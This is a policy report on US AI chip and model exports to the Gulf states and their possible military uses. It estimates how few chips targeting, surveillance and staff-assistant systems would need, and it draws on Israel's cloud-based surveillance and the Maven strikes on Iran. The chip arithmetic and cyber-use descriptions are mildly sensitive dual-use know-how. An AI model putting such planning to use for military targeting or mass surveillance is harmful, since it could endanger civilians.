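# Dual-use risks of advanced AI chips and models in the Gulf states and their effect on regional military balances

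## What AI chips and models have the Gulf states received?

Since 2025 the United States has let Gulf monarchies buy advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence, on a scale it had earlier refused them. The buyers are state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and Qatar followed with an agreement in November 2026. American cloud companies are also installing their own chips in these countries. The declared purpose is to run civilian data centres for banks, hospitals, ministries and customers abroad. But armed forces could use the same hardware, in a region with old rivalries and, in 2026, a war with Iran. Any estimate of the military effect must start with how many chips have arrived, and confirmed deliveries are a small fraction of what governments and companies have announced.

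### Chips, models and megawatts

AI chips carry out many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games. The American company Nvidia makes the GPUs in highest demand. Its GB300, the main product in the Gulf deals, combines Blackwell-generation GPUs with a general-purpose processor.

AI chips train and run models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn text, images or other data into an answer. During training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the model's output fits the data. Inference is the use of the finished model. A single answer takes very little computing, but a service with millions of users keeps many chips busy all day. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without its maker. Everyone else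 sends requests to a computer that the maker or a cloud company controls. Cloud companies also rent out chips by the hour, so a ministry in Riyadh can use a processor without owning it or knowing which building it is in. One party may therefore own the building, another operate the chips and a third keep the weights.

Builders describe these sites in megawatts because the electricity needed to run and cool the chips limits how many a building can hold. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in an American law and policy journal, equates 35,000 GB300s with a 100-megawatt data centre, or just under 3 kilowatts per chip. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, uses a ratio of roughly 500,000 chips to the gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), or 2 kilowatts each. Other published figures fit neither ratio. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025),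 a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the capacity of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi at only about 100,000 GB300s, or about 10 kilowatts each. A site's megawatt figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of chips inside, and the actual number is sometimes far lower.

### The companies

G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Its subsidiary Khazna builds data centres, and its cloud arm, Core42, rents out computing power. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, funds AI at home and abroad, including a data centre in Paris built around the French developer Mistral. Aleria, a less familiar Emirati buyer, sells "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that stay under national law and control. It is an affiliate of International Holding Company, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

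Saudi Arabia concentrated its AI effort in Humain, a company launched in May 2025, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund created a counterpart, Qai, which announced a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with the investment firm Brookfield in December 2025.

The American partners' roles differ from site to site, which affects who can see and stop a given use. Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in 2024 and runs its own Azure cloud inside G42's buildings. Under the plan Chavez describes for Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, G42 owns and pays for the site, while OpenAI, Oracle and others are to supply and operate the models and cloud services. In Riyadh, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is to run an "AI Zone" with Humain; Amazon (2025) put its size at up to 150,000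 AI chips. But Humain is to operate the "AI factories" that it is filling with Nvidia's processors. An American operator can check its customers and close an account. Where Humain runs the whole installation, that power lies with a Saudi state-owned company, subject to any conditions attached to the export licence.

Models have reached the Gulf by the same routes. Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the UAE by late 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and used them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. The UAE therefore already had advanced American AI hardware before its first shipment of 2026. Microsoft's customers can use the closed models but don't receive the weights. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them privately. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across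 KSA, USA* reported that Humain works with Nvidia's open Nemotron models. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also build their own models. Humain advertises Arabic ones, and the South China Morning Post notes that Emirati developers aim theirs at markets that products such as ChatGPT serve poorly.

### From licences to deliveries

In 2023 the United States widened its controls on AI chips, requiring sellers to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for every sale to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In September 2024 the government approved chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE, with restrictions on access and use. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped what many of them, including the UAE, could obtain. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before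 the president's Gulf tour, but the 2023 licence requirement remained in force and licences came slowly.

The tour produced the largest promises. In Abu Dhabi the two governments unveiled a 5-gigawatt, ten-square-mile campus, with Stargate UAE as its first gigawatt. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing there was reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers. At full capacity the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American firms. Humain agreed with Nvidia on up to 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, starting with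 18,000 GB300s, and with AMD on up to another 500 megawatts. At 3 kilowatts per chip, the first 18,000 would use about a tenth of the 500 megawatts agreed with Nvidia.

American operators received licences first. The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025) reported that Microsoft obtained licences in September 2025 for GB300s with the computing power of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The actual number of GB300s is much smaller, because each is as powerful as many A100s. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* noted that the initial permits under the May agreement excluded G42.

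On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy chips with computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The department did not publish those requirements. On the same day, Humain said it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. The plan divides these chips between Saudi Arabia and the United States, though reports often treat the number as a Saudi total. The approval covered about 6 per cent of the chips in Humain's plan and, for G42, enough for about 2 per cent of the planned 5-gigawatt campus.

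Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and Saudi government services reportedly began using them. The Emirati delivery took longer. On 8 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that "the first batch of advanced chips has been delivered". *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (The National, 2026) reports his remarks but does not give the number of chips. Two months later BIS allowed the UAE government, including its armed forces, and approved companies to receive such chips without a licence, but it did not do the same for Saudi Arabia.

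Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia is modest beside its earlier targets. It provides for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, with installation beginning in the last quarter of 2026 and the large deployments from mid-2027 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an American customer that The National could not name (*Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). If the chips are divided in proportion to the power, roughly 11,000 would remain for everyone else.

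### Quantities as of early December 2026

Qatar's deal came later than the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain, but its ceiling is more than eight times what Washington approved for either company. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) commits Washington to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for Qai and 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The terms cover physical and remote access and require operators to verify who their customers are. The deal promises licences, but iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a survey by a software firm with clients in the region, found no confirmed sale by 7 December. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) did report in October that Qai was deploying GPUs with Meeza, a local data-centre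 company.

The table separates four stages that press coverage often conflates. "Licensed" means that the US government has permitted the export, and "running" means that the chips are serving users.

| Country | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE; reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year | G42: up to 35,000 GB300s. Microsoft: GB300s equal to 60,400 A100s, besides earlier licences. Since July 2026 approved buyers need no licence | G42: a first batch, number unknown. Microsoft: more than 21,000 GPUs by late 2025; later deliveries unknown | Microsoft: GPUs serving cloud customers. G42: unknown. First 200 MW of the campus built but still in commissioning |
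| Saudi Arabia | Humain: up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, shared with US sites; about 27,000 GPUs in the October 2026 plan. AWS: up to 150,000 chips | Humain: up to 35,000 GB300s. Other licences: unknown | Humain: some Blackwell chips and AMD systems, numbers unknown | AMD systems live since August 2026, number unknown; some Blackwell chips reportedly serving government |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Unknown; Washington has agreed to authorise the 300,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

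The "running" column matters most for any military use, but it has almost no numbers. Its firmest Saudi entry concerns AMD rather than Nvidia. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported the companies' announcement that AMD's MI355X processors were live in the kingdom and serving Humain's customers. For the UAE, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported in December that Khazna had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts and was beginning commissioning, the testing before service. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* had promised 500 megawatts in 2026. Even 200 megawatts is enough for about 70,000 GB300s, twice what G42's licence of November 2025 allowed, so American operators or new licence-free purchases would have to fill the rest.

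Some Emirati AI capacity is outside the campus and is not included in most tallies. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates. In August, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) put Aleria's total at 16,000 chips, nearly half the number in G42's licence. It is unknown how many of Aleria's chips are installed, or where.

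Saudi construction is further behind. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that Humain and its partner DataVolt had only just begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. Another 100-megawatt site, in Riyadh, was still out to tender in October. Just Security estimates that before the war Emirati builders needed about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre. At that pace, the Red Sea site would open in mid-2028.

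### Why the chips are dual-use

AI chips are an unusually pure case of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. A program that counts container ships in satellite images can also count warships, and the processor performs the same multiplications for both. A customs officer can recognise a missile by sight but can't tell from a GB300 how it will be used, because that depends on the software, the data and the user, all of which can change in an afternoon, long after the chip has cleared customs.

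The people building Gulf AI see military customers as a real possibility. Essaid reports in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* that executives from Aleria, Nvidia and the data-storage company DDN spoke at an Abu Dhabi trade event in May 2026, naming defence applications, drone systems and video surveillance among the fields where sovereign AI would matter more. Four months later, Reuters learned from unnamed officials and executives that the UAE was redesigning its single campus as a network of dispersed sites. Stan (2026), relaying that report in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, lists "building the most sensitive military workloads inside mountains" among the ideas under discussion. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Both accounts describe intentions, and neither documents an Emirati or Saudi unit running anything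 on the chips in the table. Public evidence of such use is generally thin.

American policymakers have mostly worried that China would obtain the chips or use them remotely through a Gulf data centre. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) gives this fear as the reason Washington had held back large exports to the Gulf. Even if safeguards prevented this entirely, the buyer would still be a state with an air force, an intelligence service, neighbours it distrusts and partners in foreign wars. Licence conditions written to keep China out do little to address the military consequences of selling chips to a friendly state.

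## What can a civilian AI data centre do for an armed force?

A data centre that serves banks and ministries can also search drone video, transcribe intercepted calls, propose targets and answer staff officers' questions. A few hundred chips would cover much of this work, so even a small share of the Gulf sites' capacity matters. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, described Gulf chips and data centres as potential "accelerants" of surveillance and military AI, but it cited no Gulf force using them that way. Israel and the United States have done such work in wartime, and most of what outsiders know about its value and failures comes from their experience.

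### What goes in and what comes out

Image analysis has the longest record of military use. In the data centre, a detection model trained on labelled examples marks each object in drone video or satellite pictures that resembles a vehicle, launcher or ship. Software can also compare pictures of the same airfield from different days and flag what has moved. This saves analysts' time. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one person would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. To handle this volume, the US military uses the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir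 that puts a yellow box around each detection in a live feed for a person to confirm or reject.

An armed force can use a civilian AI data centre to process intercepted phone calls, text messages and radio traffic. One model turns speech into text, another translates it, and a search tool finds names, phrases or pairs of people talking. An intelligence service that could once listen only to a sample of calls can then search all of them, including calls made before it took an interest in the speaker. In *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), an Israeli intelligence officer described using Microsoft's cloud to find passages in which people gave each other directions. The army's own systems could then match those passages to places on a map.

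Target proposals draw on both kinds of data, along with radar tracks and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, Maven combined 179 data sources on one map in 2024. When a user selects a detected object, an algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and weapons that could strike it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, but the saving in staff is so large that much of it should remain in combat. That would matter a good deal to Gulf states,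 whose small citizen populations limit the number of trained officers.

Planning and logistics use routine data, such as stocks of fuel and spare parts, aircraft readiness, port capacity and standing orders. Optimisation software works out what should go where, and much of it runs well on ordinary processors. Officers can use language models to query this information in plain language, draft several courses of action and revise them when a runway closes. Palantir's tools for Maven include assistants that answer questions about documents a user uploads, and a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners. A headquarters gets a first draft of a plan sooner, but someone who knows which trucks and other resources are available still has to check it.

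A force can also train the software for drones and swarms in simulation. The force supplies terrain, weather, flight physics and models of the drone's sensors. Thousands of simulated aircraft then fly at once, and crashes destroy no real aircraft. The training program adjusts the control software after each attempt, rewarding flights that reach the target or keep formation under jamming. This produces a file of weights small enough to fit on the aircraft. AI chips can also generate artificial video to train this software to interpret camera images. Nvidia projects that its GB300 systems will produce such video 30 times faster than the generation before Blackwell, in real time, and markets the capability for training robots. Software that flies well in simulation often flies worse in real dust and wind, so a force still needs test ranges and real drones.

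These chips are poorly suited to engineering simulation. An engineer designing a missile enters its shape, materials and speed, and the computer calculates airflow, heat and stress, replacing some wind-tunnel runs and test firings. Such calculations usually need numbers accurate to about 16 digits, the FP64 format, because small rounding errors accumulate. AI models can use much less precise numbers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* explains that Nvidia sacrificed FP64 speed in the GB300's chips to make them faster in a 4-bit format. By Nvidia's specifications, a rack of 72 chips performs 100 trillion FP64 operations a second, a sixtieth of its speed at the next precision down. G42 and Humain each received a licence for 35,000 chips in November 2025, enough to fill about 486 racks and perform roughly 49 quadrillion FP64 operations a second. That would still be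 a respectable supercomputer, but a weapons laboratory free to choose would buy different hardware. It could use the GB300s to train a model that imitates the results of earlier simulations and gives quick, approximate answers for designs similar to those already tested.

In cyber operations, a language model can work from program code, network maps and traffic records. It can search the code for flaws, write programs that exploit them, or pick out odd behaviour on the force's own network. Attack and defence overlap, because a flaw that a force finds in its own copy of a program is also present in its enemy's copy. More chips allow more attempts in parallel, and the search is never complete, so of all the uses, this one can absorb the most computing.

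### Work that happens inside the weapon

A drone that has to recognise a tank in the last seconds of its flight needs a chip on board, because it can't wait for a reply from a data centre 500 kilometres away and jamming may cut the link altogether. A modest chip is enough. Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers for robots and cameras. In the non-military tests in Nvidia's *DS Performance*, the smallest Orin module ran a people-detection model at 256 frames a second and the largest at 970. A tank-detection model needs no more computing power, so even the smallest module could handle eight cameras at the ordinary video rate of 30 frames a second.

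A data centre can train a drone's model before it flies, then retrain it on video from lost or returning drones when the enemy changes its camouflage. It can also fuse hundreds of feeds, search months of intercepts and run a large language model, which all need far more memory and computing power than a drone can carry. A middle option is the deskside workstation Nvidia sells with a GB300 processor, which would fit in a headquarters that has no data centre. Limits on the big Gulf sites would therefore leave a lot of battlefield AI unaffected.

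### How many of 35,000 chips would it take?

Published test results allow a rough estimate for a hypothetical Gulf force that wants to run object detection on 1,000 live video feeds and give 5,000 staff officers a language model. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, so 5,000 is a reasonable number for a much smaller military. The estimate counts each GB300 as one chip.

A thousand high-definition feeds at 30 frames a second produce 30,000 frames a second. Nvidia gives the B200, a close relative of the GB300, a score of 216 on a demanding detection model, assumed here to mean frames per second. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification sheet from a chip research firm, indicates that the GB300 is no faster in the relevant number formats, so the B200 score can be used for both. Dividing 30,000 by 216 gives 139 chips, which is high for routine surveillance. With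 a much lighter detector, Nvidia processed 157 feeds on one A100, a chip from 2020. At that rate, seven A100s would handle all thousand feeds.

Language models process text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. If all 5,000 officers received answers at once, at 50 tokens a second each (roughly ten times reading speed), the system would have to produce 250,000 tokens a second. One B200 can generate up to 60,000 a second from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, according to figures that Nvidia cites. Real users send long documents and expect quick replies, and Arabic often takes more tokens than English, so the estimate assumes a tenth of that rate, which means 42 chips would be needed. The model would fit on a single GB300, which has 278 gigabytes of memory available, because its roughly 120 billion weights occupy about 60 gigabytes at half a byte each.

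The two jobs together need about 180 chips, or three racks. A more generous setup, with double the video capacity to cover breakdowns and ten automated assistants running continuously for every officer, needs about 700 chips. That is 2 per cent of the 35,000, and they would draw about 2 megawatts at the power ratio given earlier.

Training a frontier model, one that competes with the best in the world, takes far more computing. Developers rarely publish how much they use, so we assume 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about what outside analysts estimated for the largest training runs of 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may have taken more. Nvidia's specifications imply 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip in the 16-bit format common in training, without the shortcut that doubles the advertised figure. Chips in large clusters spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume they reach 40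 per cent of that speed, or 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Work | Chips | Share of 35,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection on 1,000 feeds, every frame | 139 | 0.4% | Continuous |
| Language model for 5,000 officers, all at once | 42 | 0.1% | Continuous |
| Both, with spare capacity and ten assistants per officer | About 700 | 2% | Continuous |
| Training a frontier model | 35,000 | 100% | About 165 days |
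| Training the same model on the 700 chips | About 700 | 2% | Almost 23 years |

An 8-bit format would halve the training times. Each assumption could be wrong by a factor of two or three without closing the gap. Ten thousand feeds would still take only 4 per cent of the chips.

A cap on chip numbers would therefore do little to limit everyday military usefulness. To stop even the smaller version of this staff system, Washington would have to allow a whole country fewer than 200 chips, and it has licensed up to 35,000 for G42 alone. Better software also weakens any cap by getting more output from the same chips. In April 2026 Nvidia reported that new software had raised the output of GB300 systems on one large model to as much as 2.7 times its level six months earlier.

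A cap makes it harder for a state to train its own frontier model, free of a foreign maker's conditions, but the state can avoid much of that difficulty by adapting an open model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token, so adapting a model of 100 billion weights to a billion tokens of military documents would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or a little over two hours on a single rack. The adapted model would be less capable than the best closed models, but it might be good enough to summarise reports. The number of chips matters more for open-ended work such as searching for software flaws. At the rates assumed above, 35,000 chips could generate about four million streams of text at once, while 700 chips could generate about 80,000.

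### Israel's use of Microsoft's cloud

Israel's military has done such work on ordinary commercial clouds. It already used cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the war then strained its own servers. Mednick and colleagues found from internal company data that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI tools in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the attack. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) by July 2024. Transcription and translation made up much of the AI use.

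The largest known project belonged to Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. In 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company's engineers later helped build a separate area for the unit within the Azure cloud. Until then, the unit's servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects. With Azure it began storing the calls of millions, according to *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine with Local Call and the Guardian. Sources in the unit described their aim as "a million calls an hour". According to leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. An unknown part of this belonged to other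 units, but sources told the Guardian that the intercepted calls alone took up as much as 8,000 terabytes.

At an assumed three minutes a call, a million calls an hour would fill 11,500 terabytes in less than six months. The unit lacked disk space, which a cap on AI chips does not limit. One source said it would have been cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers than to move to Microsoft. A wealthy state with its own data centre would not need to choose between the two.

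The archive's contribution to killing is less certain than its size. Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that officers had used it to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and several said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. The Israeli military told the magazine that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. Microsoft's own findings contradict that denial, at least on storage.

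Leaks revealed the project. After the first press reports in early 2025, Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025), published in May, the company said it had found no evidence of customers using its technology to target or harm people there. The joint investigation appeared on 6 August, and nine days later Microsoft ordered a second review under outside lawyers. On 25 September it told staff that it had cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's president, cited as evidence the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers had examined only Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information Microsoft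 could not access.

The Guardian's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have already moved the archive out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft stopped only specified subscriptions, and its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms that it still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. The unit lost a supplier and had some trouble, but there is no sign that it lost its data. At a site that Humain runs itself, no American operator could cut off even selected services.

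### Maven and the American strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran. According to CSIS, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Vision of Humanity reports that Central Command's count of targets struck had passed 13,000 by 9 April, or about 325 a day. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, found that more targets were hit per day in the opening days than in any American or Israeli campaign in recent decades, and around twice as many as Israel hit per day at the start of its war in Gaza.

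Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven software to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said AI tools had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, RTÉ reported. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. CSIS quoted an unnamed official who said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but nobody has published measurements from the war that would test the claim.

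How much AI contributed to the pace of the strikes remains a matter of inference. Al-Monitor (2026) assumed from the rate of strikes that Maven had been central, but reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the software's performance. Planners usually prepare the first days' targets long before a war, and the pace also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that armed forces, including China's and Ukraine's, had been bringing AI into targeting for years. The scale and speed over Iran looked new.

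The speed of American strikes did not settle the war. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still striking American positions and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. A Gulf state would face the same problem with far fewer aircraft, and software that found 500 targets a day would be of limited use if its air force could strike only 50.

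The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and Klare at more than 170. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible. Journalists have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the software's role in the error is unknown. There is also little evidence that AI makes strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, though the timing alone does not prove that Maven caused the increase.

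### What more chips would not solve

Both armed forces had years of practice, large intelligence services and their own data. Gulf forces that rented or seized computing power from a civilian site would start with less, and some of the hardest obstacles lie outside the data centre.

Secrecy is one obstacle to military use of a civilian data centre. An armed force that puts secret material on a commercial cloud exposes it to the operator and perhaps to the operator's government. The usual solution is a separate classified network, but engineers have to approve and adapt each piece of software for it. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic's language model was the only one the Pentagon had working in Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, conceded that switching to another model on such a network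 was slow. An Emirati or Saudi force could isolate a few server racks much more easily than it could equip and staff a complete classified system around them.

Good software can still identify the wrong targets if its data is wrong. If a database still lists a school as a barracks, a faster system would only lead a force to strike the school sooner. Machine translation and transcription can add errors. One Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that faulty machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew had caused targeting mistakes, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its Whisper transcription model can invent words that nobody spoke. Gulf forces have more Arabic speakers to catch such mistakes, though intercepts from Iran would mostly be in Persian. Even the Pentagon struggles to combine its records. In April 2025 the US government's audit office criticised duplicated efforts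 and restrictive data rules in the wider programme that includes Maven.

The video feeds also have to reach the data centre. If each of the 1,000 feeds needs 5 megabits a second, together they need 5 gigabits a second, which is easy for a fibre cable but hard for the satellite links that drones share over open water. Jamming reduces that capacity when a commander wants it most. A force can process some video on the drone and send back only the detections, but it then loses the footage it would need to check them.

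Analysts must also check what the software flags. The 1,000 feeds produce about 2.6 billion frames a day. If one frame in 100,000 sets off a false alarm, analysts face 26,000 false alarms a day, and at a minute each, checking them would take 54 people working eight-hour shifts. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. That skill takes longer to acquire than the hardware. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. A force has to assess its strikes to know whether its software is improving them.

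## Do advanced models add a military risk of their own?

A few hundred chips can run a military staff system, but the model determines what the system can do. The best models of late 2026 offer the biggest advantage in hacking and long software projects. A free model several months old is probably good enough for summarising reports or answering staff questions. A Gulf government can get either kind, and how it gets the model determines whether anyone abroad can see or stop its use.

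### Four ways to get a model

| Source of the model | Who abroad can see the use | Who abroad can stop it | If relations break down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service run from abroad | The maker and any cloud company in between | The maker, the cloud company or Washington | Service can end the same day |
| US model hosted in a Gulf data centre | The American operator, if the contract lets it keep records | The operator or Washington | The operator can shut the model down; the host state can seize the chips |
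| Downloaded open-weight model | Nobody | Nobody | It keeps working |
| Model the state trains itself | Nobody | Nobody, once training is over | It keeps working, but replacing it may take foreign chips |

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a paid service can end. Three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the government ordered the company to deny them to every foreign national, in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, Noqta (2026) reported. A Gulf ministry that relied on Fable would have lost it for more than two weeks over an American dispute that did not involve it.

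Developers also can't always see how customers use their models. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but its *Claude Fable 5.2* says eligible customers can, for now, keep agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data.

Abu Dhabi's government is already testing OpenAI's models on permit applications, starting with food imports, and the models run on GPUs inside the UAE (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Running a model requires loading its weights into the chips' memory, so the weights of at least one OpenAI model must be in the country. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* (Just Security, 2025) raised the possibility that a Gulf state might seize the chips if it decided AI was too important to leave in foreign hands. Seizing the chips might not capture the model, because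 the operator could erase the weights if it acted in time. The state could still load an open model onto the same chips.

The Gulf's own models have relied on foreign computing or foreign base models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, trained the largest version of Falcon in 2023 on chips in Amazon's cloud. A G42 company, an Abu Dhabi university and the American chipmaker Cerebras trained the first version of Jais, an Arabic model, on a supercomputer in California. The same university and G42 built the first K2 Think on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, though the university later replaced Qwen with its own base model. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, now a Humain product, includes versions that started from Meta's Llama 2. All four can run on a closed military network, and the Arabic ones would suit local staff work, but none competes with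 the leading American models.

### What the makers allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional weapons. They also forbid national security and intelligence work "without our review and approval", so a Gulf defence ministry can still ask for approval. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published in July, sets out principles for such decisions. It concedes that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and says strategic alignment can count in their favour but should not decide the matter. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without human judgement, but may allow help with targeting after closer scrutiny. The document also named eight countries, none of them in the Gulf, that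 had special access to OpenAI's cyber tools at the time, along with European Union institutions.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and rules out "battlefield management", but the company can loosen these limits by contract for some governments. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page from 2025, gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example and kept the ban on weapons. American use went further. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* lists operational planning and cyber operations among US agencies' uses of Anthropic's model Claude, and Claude was part of the Maven targeting system during the strikes on Iran. Anthropic refused the Pentagon two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company's public policy therefore doesn't reliably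 show what a government customer may do, and a Gulf ministry's contract might never become public.

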